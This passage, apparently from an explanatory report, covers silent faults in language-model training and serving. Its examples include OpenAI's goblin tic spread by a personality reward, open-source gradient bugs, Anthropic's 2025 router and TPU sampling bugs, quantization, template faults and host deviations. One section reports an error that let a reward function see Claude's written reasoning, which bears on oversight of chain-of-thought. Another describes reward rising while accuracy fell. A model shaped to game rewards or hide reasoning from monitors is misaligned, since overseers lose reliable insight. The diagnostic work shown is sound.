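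A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that most mentions of goblins came from Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which made them about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The Nerdy system prompt was partly responsible for the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, since it instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that training was also a cause. The company used Codex, its AI programming tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited,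 the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. The preference was therefore widespread, though this figure does not measure how large the difference in scores was.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain the goblins in other conversations. Staff tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit will stay in the setting where the model learned it.

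OpenAI also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. The reward favors playful answers, and some of those answers happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in the answers it generates during training. OpenAI then reuses some of the generated answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns by imitation. Imitating these examples makes the model still more likely to mention goblins, even without the original reward.

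GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. It inherited the habit from its fine-tuning data, which contained many examples with those words. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that had encouraged the habit, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 once Nerdy was gone, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

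Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Since they couldn't quickly remove the habit from the weights, they added an instruction to the prompt, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o a year earlier. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction to bring back the goblin references.

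The evidence is strongest for the claim that the Nerdy reward favored creature words, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. It is plausible but less certain that the habit then spread through training data. The most direct test would have been to train a second model without the reward or the affected examples, but OpenAI does not describe doing this and writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

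Mentions of goblins do little harm and are unusually easy to find, because the word is rare and anyone with access to the logs can count it. If a reward slightly favored overconfident answers, the same process could spread overconfidence from one model to the next, and searching for a single word would not reveal it.

### Loud failures and quiet ones

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a plunging test score or a spike in some training measurement. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists 16 kinds of fault in reinforcement learning for language models, and many of them are similarly easy to notice. The reward may collapse, the KL divergence may explode, or the model may start giving empty or endlessly repetitive answers. These failures can waste a lot of expensive computing time, but engineers can see them and go back to an earlier copy of the weights. Failures without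 such obvious signs are more likely to reach users, because training finishes and the model looks fine.

Training measurements can improve while the model gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Small numerical differences can also help cause obvious training failures. Developers often use one program to generate a model's answers during training and another to update the weights. Both programs hold the same weights, but they do the arithmetic slightly differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a training system without this mismatch. Comparisons with that system showed that the mismatch alone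 could contribute significantly to training collapse. An engineer might blame the collapse on the reward or the data when the cause is a rounding difference that was present from the start.

An error in Anthropic's training gave the reward function access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning out of scoring. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning.

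In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives, a simple check that it thinks would probably have caught the error. If a problem affects 8% of episodes, 100 random samples would miss it only about 0.02% of the time. But the person reading the samples would need to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. Redwood also admits that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

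### What silent bugs do to a model

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the damage from training errors. They found two silent bugs in widely used open-source training software, both affecting supervised fine-tuning.

To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, computes the gradient for each piece, adds the gradients together and then updates the weights. In September 2024, a change to a library called DeepSpeed broke this procedure for users who had moved part of the work from the graphics chip to the computer's main processor. The software still processed every piece and reported no error, but it used only the gradient from the first piece to update the weights. If a batch was split into eight pieces, seven of them had no effect on the weights.

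The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, another training program, averaged the loss. A model should learn equally from every token in the example answers, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is about 1.01, but the faulty method gives 1.5 because each token in the short piece counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one.

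Limozin and colleagues trained the same math model with and without each bug, three times per version, and averaged its scores on six tests. They also trained it with verl, a separate program that did not have the bugs.

| Training software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the lost gradients fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
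| verl | 53.8 |

The bugs had misled other researchers. Several papers had reported that new ways of mixing imitation with reinforcement learning beat the usual method, which is imitation followed by reinforcement learning. At least two of the new methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, but the bug had weakened the standard models they were compared with. After the repair, the usual method scored 3.8 points higher than the best of the new ones on math tests. With a Llama model, the difference was 22.2 points. The bugs were only part of the reason for the misleading comparisons, since one of the papers had also trained its standard model with poorly chosen settings.

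Such bugs may also affect more than test scores. Earlier researchers had reported that the Llama model could not follow a long system prompt, so they gave it a simpler one. Limozin and colleagues found that it followed the long prompt without difficulty after proper fine-tuning. If their explanation is right, the earlier researchers had mistaken an effect of faulty training for a limitation of the model.

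The faulty runs had much smaller gradients than verl's, and their average loss was different. But an engineer who had only a faulty run could not have known which values were normal.

### Why the usual charts miss them

In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) tested how often routine measurements reveal a fault. In four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pendulum and moving an object with a robot arm, they deliberately corrupted the data passing between the simulation and the training program. For example, they replaced a reward with zero, sent an out-of-date observation or reported that an attempt had ended when it hadn't. They corrupted a single value in some runs and every value of that type in others.

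When no more than a tenth of the values were corrupted, checking whether the score had improved enough during training caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing the final score with those of ten healthy runs did somewhat better, but it caught at most 21% of faulty runs when some of the values were still correct. These faults are hard to detect because healthy runs also differ from each other. Restarting a run with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events in training, generally altered the result about as much as corrupting one value did, or more.

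Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced controllers that scored within or above the normal range. But the faults had changed the weights in nearly every case, and a test of one skill cannot show what else changed. When Gou and Lu replaced every reward in the pendulum task with zero, the training log showed a final score of 0, the best possible result in that task, while the controllers' real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

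Gou and Lu had much more success when they logged what the simulation and the training program each sent and received at every step, then compared the two logs. Wherever they used this method, it caught every corrupted value that passed between the two programs and showed where the fault had begun. On the pendulum task, it typically added about 3% to the training time. The method cannot detect a fault inside the simulation, because both logs would then contain the same wrong value. The experiments used small simulated machines with frequent rewards, so the share of harmless faults could be quite different for language models.

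Studies have found many silent bugs in the software used to train language models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system that tests each part of a training run against a reference produced by other means. For example, it recomputes the loss independently. It also trains a model for one step with the learning rate set to zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, and checks that the exported model is identical to the original. In September and October 2026, the team tested five newly supported models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

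*TTrace* (2025) reports that a tool detected all 11 known silent bugs reproduced from two Nvidia training libraries, as well as three new ones that Nvidia confirmed. According to *torchtest2* (2026), TrainCheck, a tool that learns what normal training looks like from healthy runs, caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step.

These results show that silent bugs are common in training software and that engineers can find many of them before a long run. They do not show how often such bugs have changed the behavior of chatbots people use, because the researchers tested the software, not the companies' finished products.

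An independent calculation of R would probably have exposed the reversed sign in 2019, because the two results would have differed from the first step. The same check would not have caught the goblin problem, since OpenAI's software may well have computed the Nerdy reward correctly every time, and a second program using the same definition would have given mentions of creatures the same high scores.

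## What were the three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025?

Between August 5 and mid-September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic traced all of them to its router and serving stack rather than the model's weights. One bug sent short requests to servers meant for very long ones. Another put stray characters into answers, and a third sometimes removed the best next word from consideration. Most of what outsiders know about the bugs comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025.

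### One model on three kinds of chip

Customers use Claude through Anthropic's apps and API (the interface that lets other programs send requests), or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic runs the models on a mix of Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which gives it enough capacity in enough parts of the world. In 2026 Anthropic reported using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

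Anthropic wants users to get equally good answers whichever chip handles their request. Making the answers identical is hard because computers round numbers, so a result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different chips order and round their calculations differently. A Claude model is also too big for one chip, so dozens of chips share the work and exchange partial results.

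These differences rarely matter to users, but they mean that engineers can't use the simplest test of a change, which is to check that every platform produces exactly the same output. Engineers have to decide whether a small difference is harmless for each platform and configuration. InfoQ reported that Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the flexibility was "truly worth the hit to development speed and customer experience". The bugs only partly support his doubt. Two of them arose on TPUs, but the routing bug, as Anthropic describes it, was related to the length of requests, not the make of chip.

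### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens, and had configured some servers for this. From August 5, the router mistakenly sent some shorter requests to those servers, at first about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers unintentionally increased the number of misrouted requests when they made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests among servers. In the worst hour of August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

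Anthropic has not explained why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. Some open models have a weakness that might be similar. Their developers enable them to handle longer texts by rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position. Common serving programs apply the same rescaling to every request, which can make the model worse at short ones. It is not publicly known whether Claude's long-context servers used anything like this.

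The router was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on Anthropic's systems, explains that routers work this way because a server that has already processed a conversation can keep its intermediate results and avoid processing the whole text again. But this design also concentrated the bug's effects on particular people.

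Suppose 1,000 users each send 20 messages, and 5% of all messages go to a wrong server, producing 1,000 bad answers. If the router chose a new server for every message, about 640 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one or two. If it always kept a conversation on the server where it started, 50 users would get 20 bad answers each and the rest would get none. Claude's router was somewhere between these extremes, so one programmer could get many bad answers in an afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

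About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is compatible with the much lower share of requests that were misrouted, because regular users had many chances to be affected. Someone who starts 45 separate sessions, each with a 0.8% chance of landing on a wrong server, has about a 30% chance of reaching one at least once. Anthropic did not publish how many bad answers these users typically received. With a sticky router the number could be large, so the 30% figure is a poor measure of how badly the bug disrupted people's work.

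Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

### Thai characters in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers for its own API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the given context. Some people who asked a question in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, such as the Thai word for "hello". Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

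The model's weights may have produced the right probabilities for the next token, but the software that chose the token was working with the wrong ones. One bad token can lead to further errors because the model reads its own earlier output as it continues. It can also break a tool call, a command that the model must write in an exact format for another program to carry out. Anthropic's notice to customers on August 29, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), mentioned malformed responses and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code.

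That notice concerned Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and its dates match those of the misconfiguration. Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers from 17:30 UTC on August 25 until 02:00 UTC on August 28. Anthropic had therefore removed the faulty change from Opus 4.1 several days before it removed it from Sonnet 4 on September 2. It has not explained the delay or published the share of requests that the bug corrupted. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

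### The missing best token

The last bug was in the step that chooses each token. An unrestricted random draw would occasionally pick a token that makes no sense. Top-k sampling prevents this by drawing from only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling instead draws from the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen value, p. Anthropic uses top-p, usually with p at 0.99 or 0.999. Both methods require the software to find the most probable tokens, and sorting them is slow when the probabilities are spread across many chips.

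Anthropic therefore used a faster operation called approximate top-k. JAX, a library for numerical computing, includes a version with a default target of finding 95% of the true top k, or about 38 values when k is 40. One way to speed up the search is to divide the list into groups and keep only the largest value in each. The operation can then miss the fourth-largest value if it shares a group with the second-largest, but it can't miss the largest value overall, since that is also the largest in its group. Anthropic had accepted possible mistakes among the least probable tokens because such mistakes should not normally affect quality. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, a fault in Google's XLA compiler made the operation return completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be dropped.

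In an invented example, a user asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the answer so far is "Plants absorb". The model has four candidates for the next token. Top-p sampling at 0.99 would keep all four, because the three most likely have a combined probability of only 0.98.

| Next token | Correct probability | Probability after "carbon" is lost |
|---|---|---|
| carbon | 0.90 | 0 |
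| oxygen | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| CO2 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| nitrogen | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The remaining probabilities add up to 0.10, so the software divides each of them by 0.10 to make the total 1 again. In general, if P_top is the probability of the lost token, every other token's new probability is

P_new(i) = P(i) / (1 − P_top)

The chance of a wrong gas rises from 7% to 70%. If the user has set the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable token, the model will answer "oxygen" every time the fault occurs. The formula also shows that the fault is worst where the model is most certain. Losing a token with a probability of 0.30 makes the others about 1.4 times as likely, and several of them may be good, while losing one with a probability of 0.99 makes the others 100 times as likely. This matters for computer code, which has many places where only one token is right, such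 as a closing bracket.

### How an earlier fix hid the fault

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. They added a workaround and later found a cause in how the software rounded numbers. Claude's models calculated next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor is built for 32-bit numbers, so by default the compiler performs some steps at that higher precision to save time.

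In a simplified case, the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. Rounded to bf16, both become about 0.4004. If one step works at 32 bits, it gets 0.4010 as the highest probability. If the next step searches the rounded values for 0.4010, it finds no match, even for the most probable token. Anthropic's actual code was more complicated, but it failed for the same basic reason. The compiler's settings allowed steps to run at different precision, and those steps produced different results for which token was most probable.

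On August 26, 2025, Anthropic released rewritten code that fixed the precision problem. The engineers removed the December workaround at the same time because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the separate fault in approximate top-k. Either fault could make the most probable token disappear, so an engineer who saw the symptom go away had no obvious reason to suspect a second fault.

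The compiler fault was also inconsistent, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The result depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. When Anthropic's engineers ran the code that reproduced the fault on a CPU instead of a TPU, it gave the right answer.

Bjarke Roune, who led software work on an earlier generation of Google's TPUs, thinks the worst bugs are those that give wrong results only some of the time, because they can get through testing and go unnoticed for a long time. He thinks approximate top-k was not tested enough, even though he considers XLA's tests the most comprehensive of any such compiler. Another programmer, Mike Hearn, criticized Anthropic's own testing. According to InfoQ, he pointed out that the published code for the compiler fault only prints its output, whereas a unit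 test would automatically check one small piece of code whenever somebody changed it. Such a test might have caught the fault, but only if it had used a batch size that triggered it.

Anthropic worked with Google's compiler team on a fix and meanwhile replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k, which its engineers found was no longer too slow to use. They also moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

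### When each model was affected

The table follows the dates in Anthropic's postmortem. "Own service" means Anthropic's apps and API.

| Model and platform | Bug | Start | Known extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, own service | Routing | August 5 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour of August 31 | Began September 4, finished by September 16 |
| Sonnet 4, Amazon Bedrock | Routing | August 12 | Peak of 0.18% of requests | Finished by September 18 |
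| Sonnet 4, Vertex AI | Routing | August 27 | Under 0.0004% of requests | Finished by September 16 |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, own service | Corrupted output | August 25 | Share not published | August 28 |
| Sonnet 4, own service | Corrupted output | August 25 | Share not published | September 2 |
| Haiku 3.5, own service | Approximate top-k | August 25 or 26 | Confirmed, share not published | September 4 |
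| Opus 3, own service | Approximate top-k | August 25 or 26 | Probable, share not published | September 12 |
| Sonnet 4, own service | Approximate top-k | August 25 or 26 | Possible, but Anthropic could not reproduce it | Rolled back as a precaution |

Sonnet 4 was affected most. In the last week of August, its users could run into the routing bug, the corrupted output and possibly the compiler fault. This overlap helps explain why the complaints seemed to contradict each other and why Anthropic took weeks to sort them out.

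Anthropic's dates don't always agree. Its postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 for the release that triggered the compiler fault. Haiku 3.5 was therefore affected for nine or ten days, depending on the date, somewhat less than InfoQ's "almost two weeks". The postmortem dates the end of the Opus 4 corruption to August 28, but according to the August 29 notice, the company was still removing the faulty change from that model.

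The largest discrepancy is in how long the routing bug lasted. On September 9, Anthropic told customers that the bug had lasted from August 5 to September 4 and that the incident was resolved. According to the postmortem, Anthropic only began rolling out the fix on September 4 and didn't finish doing so on its own platforms until September 16. The bug lasted 30 days by the first account and up to 42 by the second. Anthropic has not published how many requests were still misrouted during those last 12 days.

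### Did Anthropic degrade Claude on purpose?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately made Claude worse to save money or computing power. In *Incident Report for Anthropic*, a September 9 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter was certain that the company had done it "100% on purpose" because Claude Code had become too popular to serve. Another guessed that engineers had accidentally distorted the model's output by setting a speed optimization too loosely. The second commenter had the wrong optimization but was closer to Anthropic's later explanation.

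The suspicion had some basis. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August", according to InfoQ. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) complained that the decline overlapped with new usage limits for Claude Code on August 28. In its August 29 notice, Anthropic wrote that it often makes changes to improve its models' "efficiency and throughput", though it intends to keep quality the same. Some readers took this as a confession. Simon Willison answered on Hacker News that such changes were compatible with Anthropic's promise not to alter a model's weights without a new version number.

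Anthropic said, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It said that infrastructure bugs alone had caused the problems users reported.

The evidence fits accidental bugs much better than a plan to save money. Anthropic described each bug in detail and showed code for the compiler bug, which Google's engineers were in a position to dispute. Inserting Thai characters into English answers doesn't save money, and sending short requests to servers set up for a million tokens is unlikely to either. The worst hour for misrouting was on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, when demand from people at work was presumably low. Anthropic also chose a slightly less efficient method to fix token selection.

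But Anthropic's efforts to run Claude efficiently did contribute to the bugs. A speed optimization corrupted the output of Opus and Sonnet, and Anthropic had used approximate top-k only because it was faster. The difference between this and deliberate degradation may not matter much to a subscriber. The blogger, who mentioned paying $200 a month, wrote, "Users don't experience intent; we experience results."

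Anthropic's claim that bugs explain all the complaints is harder to accept, because it covers far more than the three faults the company documented. The same blogger described Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words and called the model "awful". The only bug that Anthropic has confirmed in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. The blogger may have used the model during those hours, met an ordinary mistake that seemed more suspicious because so many people were complaining, or run into a fault that nobody found. Willison (2025), in *30th August 2025*, noted that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

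The blogger asked Anthropic to prove its case by publishing change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later the company published routing percentages and many of the dates, but no full record of changes. Its postmortem can show that three bugs existed and roughly when, but not that they were the only cause of lower quality. Outsiders could have tested the claim about demand and time of day by sending Claude the same tasks at busy and quiet hours for several weeks, although the three bugs would have made the results hard to interpret.

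The accusation that Anthropic deliberately lowered quality came back in spring 2026, when Claude Code got worse for other reasons. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that computing power was "a constraint across the entire industry" but that the new problems had specific technical causes. A shortage of computing power gives a company a motive to lower quality, which is a reason to want independent measurements, but it is not evidence that Anthropic acted on that motive in 2025.

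## How else can serving software corrupt the output of an unchanged model?

Eighteen months before Anthropic's three bugs, a fault in OpenAI's serving software put nonsense in ChatGPT's answers. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* quotes one reply that included the phrase "keep the line as if AI in the room", and reports that the fault seemed to affect only GPT-4.

OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), attributes the failure to an optimization introduced on February 20, 2024. The inference kernels, small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, "produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". OpenAI posted its first notice at 23:40 UTC, wrote seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and declared ChatGPT normal at 07:14 the next morning. It did not say what time the optimization went live,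 so it is unknown how long the problem went undetected. OpenAI also did not name the faulty kernels or estimate how many people got bad answers.

### How a wrong number becomes a wrong word

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a number. OpenAI wrote that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", which could mean that the kernels corrupted either the probabilities or the later step that picks a token's number. In the second case, even a tiny error produces nonsense, because neighboring numbers can stand for unrelated words. For example, 5,001 might be "river" and 5,002 might be "invoice".

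To illustrate the first case, suppose a model has three candidates to complete "The cat sat on the", with scores of 8 for "mat", 6 for "sofa" and 0 for "parliament". At a temperature of 1, "parliament" has a probability of about 0.03%. If a faulty kernel raises its score to 8, the probability becomes 47%, and the model has to continue the answer from whichever word is sampled.

The fault can corrupt many answers even if it is rare. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong token.

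### Rounding, batches and near ties

Some numerical differences are normal. Because of rounding, a sum depends on the order of the additions, including on the different chips that run Claude, and this can change which token ranks highest.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. The score for "blue" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04, while the score for "green" is 10.1. If the chip starts with 10.0, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so "green" has the higher score. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and the total rounds to 10.2, so "blue" does. At a temperature of 0, the answer changes from "green" to "blue". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "blue" only rises from about 48% to 52% if these are the only two candidates.

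*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the order does vary, but not mainly because the parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times, as many engineers have assumed. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The result changed when it processed the same row of numbers alone instead of in a large batch.

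When a server processes a large batch of requests, each core of the chip can do a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a sum between them and combine the partial totals. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, which can slightly change the result, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites one measurement of this effect, in which the open-weight model Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions in 1,000 attempts at a temperature of 0.

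Thinking Machines' remedy is kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary of the work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the modified software gave the same completion every time but took 42 seconds instead of 26 on one task.

This variation is usually harmless because it mostly affects the choice between tokens that are about equally likely. The February 2024 fault, by contrast, produced words that should have had almost no chance of being chosen.

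### Weights with too few bits

Quantization is a deliberate and much coarser form of rounding. It changes the weights, but the host usually offers the result under the original model's name. With two bits per weight, each weight can take only four values, which the software scales for each small block of weights. If the values available in a block are −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.3, three times too large. How much this affects the output depends on what the model multiplies that weight by.

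Quantizing a model to 8 bits often causes no detectable change in its output. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied three statistical tests to 8-bit copies of two small models, and none could distinguish the copies from the originals. At 4 bits, two of the tests detected both copies and the third detected one.

At two or three bits per weight, a model can stop working. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files of code-writing models from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Seven of them (2.3%), all low-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights, solved no more than six of 164 programming tasks, even though more precise versions of the same models worked. The seven did not crash or display an error. Asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one wrote the function's first line and a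 description of its purpose but omitted the code to carry it out.

Patodiya rebuilt five of these files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so nothing had corrupted them. The usual conversion method had produced models that didn't work. A more careful method first runs sample text through the model to find which weights matter most, then rounds those more accurately. With this method, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three of the four precision levels where it had failed. The 1.5-billion-weight version had worked even with the usual method, so an engineer can't tell from the method alone whether a file will work.

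### Templates and parsers

Serving software turns a conversation into a single text, with markers that show who is speaking. This format is called a chat template, and a model works best with the one it learned in training. Patodiya found two copies of a DeepSeek programming model that came without a template, so Ollama used a generic one. The copies solved 16 and 18 of 164 tasks with the generic template, while the same weights solved 98 and 101 with the right one.

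vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used serving program. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's setup produced 218.

The engineer found three faults. In one, vLLM failed to pass Kimi's template the setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passed a template only the settings that the template explicitly declared, and Kimi's template had not declared this one. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text. The engineer located the fault by preparing the text outside vLLM, which made most of the failures disappear.

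The second fault affected conversations with an empty message. vLLM converted the message into a list, and the template pasted the list's computer code into the conversation. The third fault was in the parser, which reads the model's commands. It could only read names such as "functions.search:2", so when the model wrote "search:2", the parser failed and discarded a usable command. Moonshot's service had avoided this by correcting names like "search:2" in the conversation history before sending it to the model.

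After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because the model tried to use tools the user had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that limits which tokens the model can choose. So some of the reliability that customers credit to Kimi K2 comes from the software around it, which other hosts have to build too.

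### The same model at different hosts

Several groups have compared companies that host the same open-weight models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether services for four Llama models produced text with the same probabilities as Meta's released weights. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether Kimi uses tools in the same cases on other hosts as it does on Moonshot's own service. Wang and colleagues counted input tokens, since a surplus suggests that a host has added text. Parikh gave each service prompts with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell", and compared its answers with those from the model's other hosts.

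| Study | Services tested | Basis of comparison | Services that deviated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31, for four Llama models | Text from the released weights | 11 (35%) |
| Moonshot AI, November 2025 | 12, for Kimi K2-0905 | Tool use on Moonshot's service | 2 (17%) |
| Moonshot AI, November 2025 | 11, for Kimi K2 Thinking | Tool use on Moonshot's service | 2 (18%) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 75, for various open-weight models | Token count under the official template | 44% |
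| Parikh, October 2026 | 96, for 13 models | One-word answers from other hosts | 22 (23%) |

The test by Gao and colleagues can report a different model when only the prompt has changed, so these percentages don't measure how many services are broken. Wang and colleagues ran the test on five small models with unchanged weights, adding only a system message. It reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials, and for three of the models a system message consisting of a single space was enough. Some of the 11 deviating Llama services may have had the right weights and an extra sentence in the prompt.

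Parikh's results also suggest that most deviations come from settings. Of the 22 services that differed from their peers, 18 still matched their advertised model more closely than any of the 93 other models in the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 services and never at three. Of the four services that failed identification, one was probably the right model with reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained. The last was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers identified it as Gemma, and its token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The host insisted it was serving Meta's official release, but the service soon disappeared from OpenRouter.

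Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly to allow for normal variation. With Kimi K2-0905, these runs scored an average of 84% for agreement on when to use a tool, so Moonshot accepted scores above 80% from other hosts. Nebius scored 51% and Groq 70%, although all of Groq's tool calls were correctly formed. Together scored above 80%, but 28% of its calls were malformed. Moonshot competes with these companies, which gives it a reason to publicize their mistakes, but it has published its testing program and half of the test requests.

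Whether customers notice a deviation depends on what they use the model for. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that all nine hosts of Llama 3.3 70B got every answer right in a simple classification test. In a small math test, accuracy at 11 hosts ranged from 40% to 75%. One host's copy was close to normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Expensive hosts were generally faster, but price did not reliably predict accuracy, and two hosts advertising the same numerical precision could give very different results.

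### When the chip is wrong

Correct software can also give wrong answers on faulty hardware. A processor can return an incorrect result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The effect of one wrong bit depends on its position. In the 16-bit bf16 format, changing the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while changing the first bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

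Meta found silent data corruption in about one in 1,000 of its machines, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions during Llama 3's training to such corruption, and cites reports that it occurred every week or two while Google trained Gemini.

The figures for Llama and Gemini can't be converted into a rate of bad chatbot answers, because they describe training, in which thousands of chips work on one calculation, and include only errors that somebody noticed. If a model runs on four machines, Meta's figure implies that about 0.4% of its copies include an affected machine, but such a machine may calculate correctly most of the time. A faulty chip would spoil only the requests that reached it, so a few users might get bad answers that engineers could not reproduce on other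 machines.

### What reference outputs can catch

Engineers can look for all these faults by saving outputs from a setup they trust and comparing new outputs with the saved ones. If the software is deterministic, they can require an exact match on the same kind of chip, which will catch even one wrong bit if it changes the output. Otherwise, they can mistake the effect of a small fault for harmless variation.

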